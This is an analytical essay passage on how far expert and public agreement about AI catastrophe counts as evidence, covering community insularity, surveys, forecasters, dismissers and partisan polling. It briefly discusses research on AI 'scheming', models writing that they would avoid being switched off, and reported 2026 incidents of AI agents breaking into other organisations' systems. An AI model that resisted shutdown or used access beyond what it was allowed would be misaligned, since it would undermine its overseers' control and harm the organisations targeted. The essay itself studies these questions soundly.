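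Geology students also learn what geologists believe from people who believe it. But a geologist who doubts a theory of earthquakes can usually remain a geologist, whereas someone who concludes that AI poses no great danger has little reason to stay in AI safety. The field may still be right about the danger, but because doubters have little reason to stay, the fact that almost everyone in it takes the danger seriously is very weak evidence that the danger is real.

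### Chimpanzees and scheming machines

A close community can also misread its evidence. In the 1970s, several teams tried to teach sign language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe reportedly signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan, and her teachers thought she had invented a compound word. She may just have been naming the water and the bird separately. Herbert Terrace had hoped that his own chimpanzee, Nim, would learn to form sentences. After reviewing video recordings, he concluded in 1979 that Nim was largely imitating signs his teachers had just made.

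Christopher Summerfield and colleagues argued in 2025 that research on AI "scheming" risks the same mistake. An AI system schemes if it secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. In the passage Transformer quotes, they say researchers who sincerely fear powerful AI may read too much into apparently rogue behaviour, and that a small set of overlapping authors from one tight-knit community wrote most of the papers. They do not dismiss the danger, but they want stricter research.

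The comparison is a fair warning about using what models write as evidence. If a model writes that it would like to avoid being switched off, readers have to decide whether this is a plan, an echo of science fiction in its training data, or a response to the experimenter's wording. Readers who all expect scheming may all decide it is a plan. One remedy would be to have people with no stake in the answer judge the transcripts without knowing what the experimenters hoped to find, much as Terrace used his recordings to check his own impressions.

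Sympathetic readings of transcripts are less of a problem for the 2026 incidents in which AI systems got into other organisations' computers, because whether a break-in occurred does not depend on them. Explaining why the system did it still requires interpretation, so researchers who call such an incident scheming need evidence beyond the damage.

### Disagreement inside the core

People in the community disagree more than this picture might suggest. *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts held between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven accepted to some degree the familiar story in which an AI with the wrong goals seizes power, and two explicitly rejected it. Three thought campaigning for a pause in AI development was a mistake, while one supported a pause.

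The experts also feared different things. Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at around 1 per cent and the chance of permanent, extreme inequality at about 5 per cent. Gillian Hadfield worried that AI systems that cannot follow social rules would destroy the trust that banks and courts depend on. Alex Turner thought a takeover was possible, but only if a person or government ordered it. He argued that language models usually interpret instructions as people intend them, whereas older arguments assumed that AI would take instructions literally.

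They also criticized their own side. Nine thought the field had relied too heavily on abstract argument, eight called it too insular, and four thought too many of its members followed a few leaders instead of thinking for themselves.

Dellsén would count some of this disagreement on neighbouring questions in the community's favour. But the 17 interviews are a poor guide to how common dissent is, because the interviewer chose people partly for their range of opinion. He also spoke only to people who at least partly accepted that AI threatens human existence. The interviews show that members can disagree about how a catastrophe would happen, but not whether they could say there will be none and still belong.

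Miller requires that people who agree accept the same claim, but Belrose and a believer in AI takeover may not. Both think AI might do terrible and lasting harm, though each thinks the other's main reason is weak. A layperson who counts both as support for "AI catastrophe" may be combining two different forecasts, each with only one supporter.

Effective altruists also disagree about how much AI should matter to them. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that, among about 250 active members, about 30 per cent agreed that the movement's shift towards causes affecting the distant future, such as AI risk, had been good, and about 35 per cent disagreed. Respondents expected much more support from other members than the survey found. Members as well as outsiders can overestimate how much a community agrees, and members who do may keep their doubts to themselves.

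Rethink Priorities, which runs the movement's own survey, disputed this impression. In its larger samples, which included more than 500 employees of effective altruist organisations, the most committed members put AI and biological risks above global poverty and animal welfare, while less committed members leaned towards poverty. The two teams asked different questions, and both results may be right. More committed members may worry more about AI because people become more worried as they learn more, or because members who disagree drift away. Excessive attention to AI and similar risks was one of the more common complaints among people dissatisfied with the movement. A survey that followed the same people for several years, including those who left, could separate the two explanations.

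### Did the friendships come first?

The usual reply to the charge of insularity is that early believers were bound to know one another. Transformer largely accepts this, noting that the field worked almost alone for nearly a decade. Krueger recalls that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". If only a few dozen people take an idea seriously, they will read one another's drafts, hire one another and sometimes marry. They would do this whether the idea was good or bad, so an outsider can learn almost nothing about its merit from how close the community is.

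The reply is good for the people who came first but weaker for those who joined an existing community. Many LessWrong readers seem to have arrived through fan fiction, a blog or a friend, and some presumably met the argument about AI only after they had come to like the people making it. People often learn true things this way, but it makes their agreement less independent of the founders'. Closeness, whatever caused it, also affects what people hear and say. Friends who share an office hear the same rumours and read the same forum posts, and it is awkward to tell a flatmate that her work is unnecessary.

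### Two public statements

The wider group is most visible in two public statements. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence call to treat the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and several leading Chinese researchers. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Hinton and Bengio signed this statement too, as did Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, the Democrat Susan Rice and the Republican strategist Steve Bannon.

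The signatories are, on paper, an unusually varied group. Few people would expect Bannon and Rice to share an ideology, and most of the signatories have never had a job in AI safety. The lists therefore look impressive by Tucker's standard.

But organisations in the core wrote both statements and collected the signatures. The lists of signatories also leave out everyone who declined to sign, so they cannot show what share of any profession agrees. Surveys that contact researchers at random are better evidence of that.

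The wording raises Miller's problem of shared standards again. Someone could sign the 2023 sentence because they put the chance of extinction at 50 per cent, or because they put it at 1 per cent and think even that is too high. The 2025 statement named lost jobs, lost freedom and threats to national security as well as extinction, and a signatory may care about only one of these. As at the Cairo conference, loose wording could attract a wide range of people. The signatures are good evidence that many different people want governments to act, but weaker evidence about the probability of AI catastrophe, on which most of the celebrities and politicians have no special knowledge.

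### Hinton, Bengio and the question of independence

Hinton and Bengio do have special knowledge, since they helped to invent the methods behind today's AI. How much their agreement adds depends on how far their errors resemble the core's. Suppose 100 core researchers each estimate the danger, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. By the formula given earlier, their average is only as accurate as about 2.0 independent opinions. Now add one equally reliable outsider and weight everyone's opinion in the best way:

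| Correlation between the outsider's errors and each core member's | Effective number of opinions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 |
| 0.2 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 |

An outsider whose mistakes are independent of the core's adds as much as half the value of the whole core, while one who makes the same mistakes adds nothing. Nobody has measured how closely outsiders' mistakes correlate with the core's, so an observer has to look for indirect signs.

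The simplest sign is whether the person ever heard the argument and rejected it. Hinton knew the argument long before he endorsed it. According to a *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, Hinton told him when they met in 2015 that he did not expect such AI before 2070. He publicly changed his mind in 2023, after language models had improved much faster than he had expected. Bengio also brought his estimate forward after seeing ChatGPT. Neither had reached the subject entirely alone, but Goldman does not require complete independence. Someone who resisted the argument for years before accepting it adds more than someone who accepted it at nineteen.

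A newcomer's agreement is also better evidence if he gives reasons of his own. Hinton's main reason came from his work on computer hardware. Many copies of a digital model can each learn from different data and then pool what they have learned by sharing their internal settings, which human brains cannot do. This is a reason to think that machines could overtake people, and it owes little to Bostrom. It gives less support to the further claim that such machines would turn against people. On that claim, Hinton's reasoning is closer to the core's. He argues, for example, that gaining more control would help a system achieve almost any goal. So his agreement is probably more independent on how capable AI will become than on what it will then do.

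Timing can mislead, because the core was also growing quickly in the same years. Donors gave far more money for work on AI policy in 2023 than in 2018, and newspapers that had ignored the subject began to report it. If scientists changed their minds because of what the new systems could do, those who worked most closely with them should have changed first, including people who had never met anyone from the core, whereas if publicity changed their minds, their opinions should have followed the news coverage. A study that recorded when a large sample of researchers changed their minds, what they had read and whom they knew would help decide between these explanations.

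In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to design safer AI, with support from donors who also fund the core. Their funding cannot explain the opinion he had expressed two years earlier, but it makes his later statements slightly less independent than his first.

Finally, Hinton's and Bengio's views are not independent of each other. They worked on neural networks together for decades, when few others believed in the approach, and both learned that the majority can badly underestimate what such networks will do. That lesson may be leading them to the right conclusion again, or it may be making them too ready to expect another surprise. Yann LeCun went through the same years with them and shared the Turing Award, yet he dismisses the danger, so their common history cannot fully explain why the other two are afraid.

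## Who dismisses AI catastrophe, and what the wider field thinks

Yann LeCun spent his career alongside Hinton and Bengio, but he has less in common with many of the other people who dismiss AI catastrophe. They include fierce critics of the technology industry and people who have made fortunes in it. Some think a catastrophe is nearly impossible, some think it is unlikely, and some think other problems should come first whatever the odds. Nobody seems to have surveyed the dismissers as a group, so most evidence about their backgrounds comes from a few prominent people.

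### Current methods will fall short

LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told the French publication Alliancy in September 2026 that large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. He thinks such intelligence is possible and hopes to reach it by other methods. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists his estimate of the chance of catastrophe as below 0.01 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for Bengio. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), he says, "I think capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger," because AI will control what information people see.

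Oren Etzioni, the founding head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, also thinks the danger is remote. Broad and Metz quote him in *AI could possibly end humanity* as saying "We are very far away". He would worry about an escaped virus long before an escaped AI.

Many researchers share LeCun's doubts about current methods. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews polled 103 people who had published on AI. According to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 52 per cent said that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would need a fundamental breakthrough. (The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person.) But only 8 per cent thought it not at all plausible that a self-improving AI could become a major risk to humanity within five years. So most of those who thought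 a breakthrough was necessary did not rule out that risk.

The psychologist Steven Pinker has a more basic objection. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander quotes him as arguing that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that later models will at some point pass humans in the same sense. This answers the first half of Pinker's argument better than the second. If a machine has to wait for experiments, it will learn more slowly than some people fear, but it could still become dangerous without knowing everything.

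### Slow change that people can manage

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to matter a great deal. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare it to electricity and the internet, and call it a tool that people can and should control without drastic new policies. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

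Their main opponents are at the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's non-profit. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several of their claims, including these:

- People and organisations will be slow to adopt advanced AI.
- There are strict limits on how fast AI can progress.
- Superintelligence is somewhere between meaningless and impossible.
- People can keep AI under control even if it does not share their aims.

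The two sides agree about the near future. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor (2025) and some of those opponents predict that AI will behave mostly like an ordinary tool until strong AGI arrives, and that it will still fail at some routine tasks through at least 2029. Since they disagree about almost everything afterwards, their agreement is more informative than either side's prediction would be alone. The paper leaves open whether people could control a much more capable system.

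Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has a validated method for estimating the probability of extinction from AI, and they do not offer a low estimate in place of the high ones. They make this argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an AI as Normal Technology essay that they republished in the autumn of 2026. If they announced an 80 per cent chance that aliens would land within ten years, they say, people would rightly ask for evidence. They also hold that a liberal state should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

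Michael Vermeer of RAND, a research organisation, likewise calls extinction forecasts "prophecies" because they depend on assumptions nobody can test. According to the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), he and his colleagues examined whether nuclear weapons, pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate could cause extinction. They concluded that it "cannot be ruled out", but that anyone attempting it would have to overcome significant constraints.

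The complaint about unreliable numbers is fair, but it applies equally to LeCun's estimate of 0.01 per cent, since nobody can know the danger is small without being able to estimate it. A government that does nothing is also acting on a guess, though Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that restricting people needs more justification than leaving them alone.

### Present harms first

The linguist Emily Bender, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru think talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI companies already harm. Hanna and Gebru used to work at Google. Gebru lost her job there in 2020 (Google says she resigned) in a dispute over a paper she had written with Bender on the dangers of language models. She then used money from charitable foundations such as MacArthur and Ford to found the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Hanna also works.

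In March 2023 Gebru, Bender and two colleagues responded to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They wrote that the harms of "so-called AI are real and present" and come from the people and companies that use it. Bender and Hanna made a similar case in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. During the alarm about AI in autumn 2026, Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* quoted Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She objected that journalists listened in awe to anyone from the industry, whether hopeful or fearful, and ignored critics or treated them as token sceptics.

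These critics make two claims that are easy to confuse. One is that present harms deserve more attention, which might be right even if the chance of extinction were 10 per cent. The other is that language models don't understand anything and that their makers exaggerate the models' abilities. Only the second claim bears on how likely a catastrophe is, and it has become harder to defend as the models have improved.

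Scepticism about language models does not always lead people to dismiss AI catastrophe. The psychologist Gary Marcus, one of the models' most persistent critics, thought Jacob Coxon exaggerated how soon AI would become dangerous. But he called Coxon's account of thinking inside AI companies disconcerting and plausible, according to Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*. The article also says that mostly left-leaning critics were dismissing the warnings by reflex, but this is one writer's impression.

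### Investors and executives who want speed

Marc Andreessen comes closest to calling a catastrophe impossible. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI companies and pays for political campaigns about AI. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) he called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error", arguing that AI is not alive and doesn't want anything. His argument has the same weakness as Seymour's comparison of language models with thermostats, since a machine can do harm without wanting to.

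Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI. In June 2025 he told reporters in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said, and objected to the idea that AI is so frightening that only a few companies should build it. His disagreement is partly about who gets to build AI and partly about jobs, so it is little evidence of how likely he thinks extinction is.

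Both men would lose money if governments slowed AI development, so their reassurances are weak evidence of safety.

### Opposed values, unrelated reasons

Bender and Andreessen have not accepted the same claim about AI, so their agreement does not pass Tucker's test for a shared bias, even though their politics and financial interests are very different. Andreessen expects AI to transform the world for the better, while Bender thinks its makers are selling an illusion. These views of the technology are far apart and cannot both be right.

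| Who | Main reason for dismissing the danger | Would the reason rule out a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Language models will not reach human-level intelligence | No, because another method might |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Change will be slow enough to manage | Mostly, if people can keep control of later systems |
| Bender, Hanna and Gebru | Present harms deserve the attention | No |
| Andreessen | Machines have no desires | Only if a catastrophe requires desires |

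Each group also has its own possible bias. Critics of the industry are inclined to distrust its leaders, investors want to protect their investments, and scientists who favour a rival method have a reason to play down the dominant one. Miriam Solomon describes a similar situation, in which separate biases happen to favour the same conclusion. If each of the four groups had an independent 80 per cent chance of dismissing the danger whatever the evidence, all four would do so 41 per cent of the time, so their agreement would not be much of a coincidence.

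Unrelated reasons do help the dismissers in one way, because only one reason has to be right. Suppose AI has a 40 per cent chance of stalling for several decades and, if it doesn't stall, people have a 40 per cent chance of being able to control it. The chance that AI either stalls or can be controlled is then 1 − 0.6 × 0.6, or 64 per cent. That would be a substantial reason for optimism, but it depends on how good each argument is, not on how many kinds of people dismiss the danger.

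People who dismiss AI catastrophe mostly agree that forecasts of extinction should not dominate AI policy. Because they are a varied group, their agreement gives this narrower claim some support, though their reasons differ. Narayanan and Kapoor object to the quality of the forecasts, while Andreessen objects to almost any restriction.

### Company money in universities

Many university researchers also depend on technology companies, so they may not be impartial on the question. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined computer science departments at four leading North American universities and found that more than half the academics whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023) that about 70 per cent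 of people with new AI doctorates went into industry in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004. Over roughly the same period, the share of papers at leading conferences with at least one author from industry rose from 22 to 38 per cent.

Tobacco companies clearly wanted one answer from research, but it is much less clear what AI companies want researchers to say about catastrophe, because Amodei warns of the danger and Huang plays it down. Company money probably has more effect on which methods researchers study, since work on very large models needs computers that few universities can afford. That influence might lead academics to overrate those methods and so expect powerful AI too soon. The money might equally make them reluctant to criticise a likely employer. Neither study compared the views of academics who took company money with those of academics who did not, so nobody can yet say which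 effect is stronger.

### What AI researchers say

The best-known evidence about the wider field comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Katja Grace has led all four surveys (Grace 2025). Alexander used the latest, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, to show that worry is not confined to AI companies. According to the Hungarian business publication Portfolio (*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, received 2,052 replies (about 10 per cent), and analysed 1,580 of them.

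The main question asked for the probability that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023. The mean was 18.3 per cent, only about two points above the 2023 mean of 16.2 per cent reported in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). People tend to answer such questions with round numbers like 5 and 10, so a small shift in opinion can double the median.

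People often misquote the result as the chance of extinction alone. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for example, told TVW that the median researcher sees "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". The question also covered permanent disempowerment, so a respondent who expects machines to run the world while people live on could give a high number.

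Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the answers were 1 per cent or lower and a quarter were 25 per cent or higher, and he concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. Yet about three quarters gave at least 1 per cent, so LeCun's figure of less than 0.01 per cent is far from typical. Respondents disagree about how large the danger is, but most would not call it negligible.

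They do not usually treat it as the most urgent problem either. Portfolio reports that 83 per cent found the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, compared with 46 per cent for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. In another study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 per cent named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose three concerns for the next five years from 24 kinds of risk. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 27 per cent of their lists.

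These results are compatible, because someone can think a 10 per cent risk of disaster is real and still worry more about what AI is doing this year. The answers also depend heavily on how a question is worded. The AI Impacts respondents gave a median date of 2042 for when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for when machines could take over every occupation, although the two outcomes sound similar.

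The researchers also disagree about what to do. When AI Impacts asked which pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose faster, 29 per cent the current pace and 34 per cent slower. But 72 per cent wanted more AI safety research.

Other specialists are just as divided. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a Swedish newspaper's questionnaire to 50 researchers and experts in the Nordic countries. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University put the chance of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050 at 60 to 80 per cent. Others thought the chance was low, and a third group said nobody knows enough to give a figure.

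*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers about this risk, using the AI Impacts wording. The models' answer matches the researchers' median. But the match is hardly independent evidence, because the models learned from much of the same text as the researchers, and that text may well have included reports of earlier surveys.

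### What forecasters say, and how they have done

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, debated long-term risks. According to The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the superforecasters put the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2.1 per cent, and the chance that it would cause extinction at 0.38 per cent. The AI specialists put them at 12 and 3 per cent. Both groups had incentives to explain their reasoning and persuade each other, but their estimates remained far apart.

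The philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth. She also thinks the wide range of predictions shows that "we are clueless". A good record of forecasting elections and wars may be little help in predicting an event that has never happened.

Some of the superforecasters' short-term forecasts about AI have already failed. They gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. AI Impacts' respondents also moved their median date for machines that outperform people at every task, from 2059 in the 2022 survey to 2042 two years later.

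The institute now runs a continuing panel of experts, which Narayanan advises. In spring 2026, the panel's median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. Portfolio notes that the panel expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. The institute has said that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

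These errors weaken any reassurance that depends on AI improving slowly. They are less relevant to whether powerful AI would turn on people, and a superforecaster who expected it to stay under control has not been proved wrong. One of Hanania's readers points out that forecasters may also give low estimates because they expect governments to step in, in which case the estimates would be no argument against regulation.

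In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) describes a newer project in which AI systems also forecast smaller disasters, such as one that kills a thousand people. Such events can happen soon enough to test the forecasts. The AI systems put the probability of the largest category, the death of about a tenth of humanity, below 0.5 per cent by 2030 and below 5 per cent by 2050.

### Differences within the field

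A Pew Research Center survey of about 1,000 American AI experts, conducted in 2024 and published in 2025, asked about AI's general effects, not about extinction. Portfolio reports that 56 per cent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. Among the experts, 63 per cent of the men expected a positive effect, but only 36 per cent of the women did. If half the experts had been women, the overall figure would have been about 50 per cent. As with nuclear technology, a mostly male field may be more relaxed about AI than a mixed one would be.

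Experts' views also vary by employer and region. Pew found that experts at universities were less confident that companies would develop AI responsibly than experts at private companies were. In AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016, researchers from Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task in about 30 years, while North Americans expected it in about 74. None of these comparisons directly measures fear of catastrophe. Portfolio adds that the latest survey probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts sampled.

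### Who studies the arguments

Estimates of the danger rise steeply with people's interest in it. The table gives median answers, though the questions differed slightly.

| Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 10% |
| 59 leading figures in AI safety and related fields, 2026 | The same, before 2100 | 25% |
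| Audience at a Harvard event on the subject | The same | 40–60% |

The Harvard audience had chosen to attend an evening event on AI and extinction. They gave these answers before it began, so their high estimates cannot be due to anything the speakers said.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts. Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that protecting themselves and gaining resources would be useful to systems with very different goals. The experts least familiar with such ideas were also the least concerned about AI catastrophe.

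Selection could explain why people who know the arguments for AI catastrophe well are more likely to believe them, though people who fear catastrophe may take this pattern as a sign that the arguments convince anyone who studies them. Suppose 1,000 computer scientists read a short introduction, and 300 find it plausible. Half of those 300 go on to study the subject, but only 5 per cent of the other 700 do. The group that knows the subject well then includes 150 people who were already inclined to believe the arguments and 35 who were not. About 81 per cent of the group would be believers, even if further study never changed anybody's mind.

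The same selection makes the dismissers' agreement less informative. Most of the 700 doubters in the example never look at the arguments again, so their continued doubt shows only that a short introduction did not convince them. A chemist who has never read about astrology is entitled to ignore it because astronomers have already tested many of its claims. But the people best placed to find a flaw in the arguments for AI catastrophe have often decided that reading them is not worth the time.

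Selection may also affect who answers a survey. About 760 people told AI Impacts that the chance of disaster was at least 10 per cent. They were half of those who answered the question but only 4 per cent of those invited. AI Impacts found that most of the groups it could check responded to its 2023 survey at similar rates, but it could not look up how worried people were about AI. A better test of the arguments would be to pay a random sample of AI researchers to study them and the best replies, then compare their estimates with those of a similar sample who had not studied them.

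## How opinion on AI risk divides politically

People who have not studied the arguments about AI catastrophe may adopt their party's opinion, and researchers also have party loyalties. If fear of AI became a left-wing opinion, politics might explain why left-leaning researchers agree that the danger is serious. In 2023 that explanation would have been weak, because American liberals and conservatives were about equally worried that AI would end humanity. Since then liberals have become much more worried, while conservatives' views have hardly changed.

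### Extinction, jobs and regulation

Many people dislike AI for reasons unrelated to extinction, so the exact wording of poll questions matters. ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 2,545 American adults from 9 to 13 October 2026. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 33 per cent saw a high risk that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction, and 65 per cent saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs. The table gives percentages by party. Its row on jobs comes from a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July, published in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the other rows come from the October poll.

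| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk of human extinction | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| AI will have a negative effect on jobs over ten years | 66 | 50 | 16 |
| High risk that people lose the ability to make decisions without AI | 68 | 55 | 13 |
| High risk of greater economic inequality | 66 | 36 | 30 |
| The federal government does too little to regulate AI | 80 | 54 | 26 |

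The widest gaps are over inequality and regulation, which the parties argued about long before AI. Most Republicans want more regulation, but only about a quarter see a high risk of extinction, so at least 30 per cent want more regulation without seeing a high risk. Some of them may think even a small risk is too much, but others are probably concerned about jobs or children. Support for regulation is therefore a poor measure of how many people fear a catastrophe.

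Question wording also affects poll results a great deal. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 per cent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that only 27 per cent of 3,008 registered voters surveyed a few months earlier called extinction from AI likely. Someone who puts the chance at 2 per cent could reasonably be concerned about extinction without thinking it likely.

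A Politico poll of 2,064 adults in mid-September let people choose between several levels of AI risk, and classed them as left or right by their 2024 presidential vote. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 17 per cent on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Another 26 per cent of the left and 17 per cent of the right saw a significant risk, while 29 per cent of the left and 27 per cent of the right saw a moderate one. The two sides differed more over pausing AI development, which 58 per cent of the left and 44 per cent of the right favoured.

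### How the gap has moved

Polls by different companies are hard to compare, but a few pollsters have asked the same question more than once. The first row of the next table, on extinction, compares liberals with conservatives and comes from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The other rows compare Democrats with Republicans. The second row comes from Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025), the third from its *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), and the last from Annenberg.

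| Opinion | Dates | Left (%) | Right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned about AI ending humanity | 2023 to September 2026 | 42 to 61 | 45 to 44 |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 2023 to June 2025 | 46 to 51 | 59 to 50 |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI | 2024 to February 2026 | 54 to 74 | 70 to 61 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Feb–March to June–July 2026 | 77 to 80 | 53 to 58 |

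In the first three rows, the right was at first more worried or distrustful than the left and later less so, although the gap over AI in daily life was only one point by June 2025. The last row shows no such reversal. The parties may have moved slightly closer together in 2026, but with about 500 Republicans in each survey, a five-point rise could be chance.

The partisan gap over extinction probably opened late. In October 2025 Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI. In February and March 2026, 46 per cent of Democrats and 37 per cent of Republicans told YouGov they were concerned that some technology would end the human race, though the question did not mention AI. By 18–21 September, 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans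 expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

Democrats are also more likely than Republicans to say that AI is developing too fast. In May, 77 per cent of Democrats and 68 per cent of Republicans told YouGov so. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a later poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, in which about three quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans agreed. The gap was wider in the later poll, but some of the increase may come from the change of pollster. Opinion can also change quickly without the parties' influence. Between March and June 2025, the share of all Americans concerned about AI ending the human race rose from 37 to 43 per cent in YouGov's surveys.

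American parties are an unusual pair, and left and right may divide differently on AI in other countries. *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 study of what the public wants from regulation, compares left and right more generally. It analysed 14,239 observations and found that people's politics mattered much less than how risky they thought AI was. In its two sets of estimates, the coefficients were 0.63 and 0.53 for seeing a high risk, 0.09 and 0.17 for being on the left, and −0.04 and 0.06 for being on the right. However, the analysis compares people who see the same level of risk, so it would hide much of the influence of politics if politics affects how risky people think AI is.

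### Where politicians stand

President Donald Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax" and opposes slowing development because he fears China would gain an advantage. In September 2026, Axios reported his claim that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. On 29 September, he and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary.

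Not all Republicans share his view. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. In the October poll, 80 per cent of Republican voters who identified with Trump's MAGA movement approved of how he was handling AI, compared with 49 per cent of other Republicans.

Democrats are more united against the president than behind any one policy. Senator Chris Van Hollen wants mandatory safeguards and testing. California, which Democrats govern, became the first state to regulate chatbots in 2025. Bernie Sanders, an independent who sides with the Democrats, has proposed banning superintelligence. Campaign money may harden these positions. Investors such as Marc Andreessen's firm pay for political campaigns about AI, which gives candidates a reason to take the side their donors prefer.

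Voters have not yet settled on which party they trust more to handle AI. In September, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead on this question in a New York Times/Siena poll. The ABC poll in October put Democrats ahead by 26 per cent to 19, but 49 per cent trusted neither party. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked during the 2024 campaign whether Kamala Harris or Donald Trump would do better on various issues, Democrats and Republicans differed by 65 points on AI regulation, which was still the smallest gap among the issues tested.

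### One coalition and its fears

On 15 September 2026 Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, headlined the Pro-Human Assembly, a forum in Washington. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports that speakers there called for a much stronger response to AI. Agreement on this between a socialist and a nationalist seems to pass Tucker's test.

But Miller also requires that people who agree accept the same claim. In the remarks Common Dreams quotes, Sanders complained that a handful of the world's richest people were making almost all the decisions about AI and that the public had had virtually no say. Someone could agree with this and still think AI could never cause human extinction. Sanders does seem to take extinction seriously, since he promised his bill in response to Jacob Coxon's warning. Bannon's position is harder to establish, because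 the 2025 statement he signed against superintelligence named extinction as only one of several dangers.

The two men clearly agree that government should control AI more tightly, and their political differences make that agreement harder to dismiss as ideology. But it is much weaker evidence that AI might kill everyone. Neither is an expert on the technology, and a journalist would have to ask each of them about extinction separately to find out whether they agree on it.

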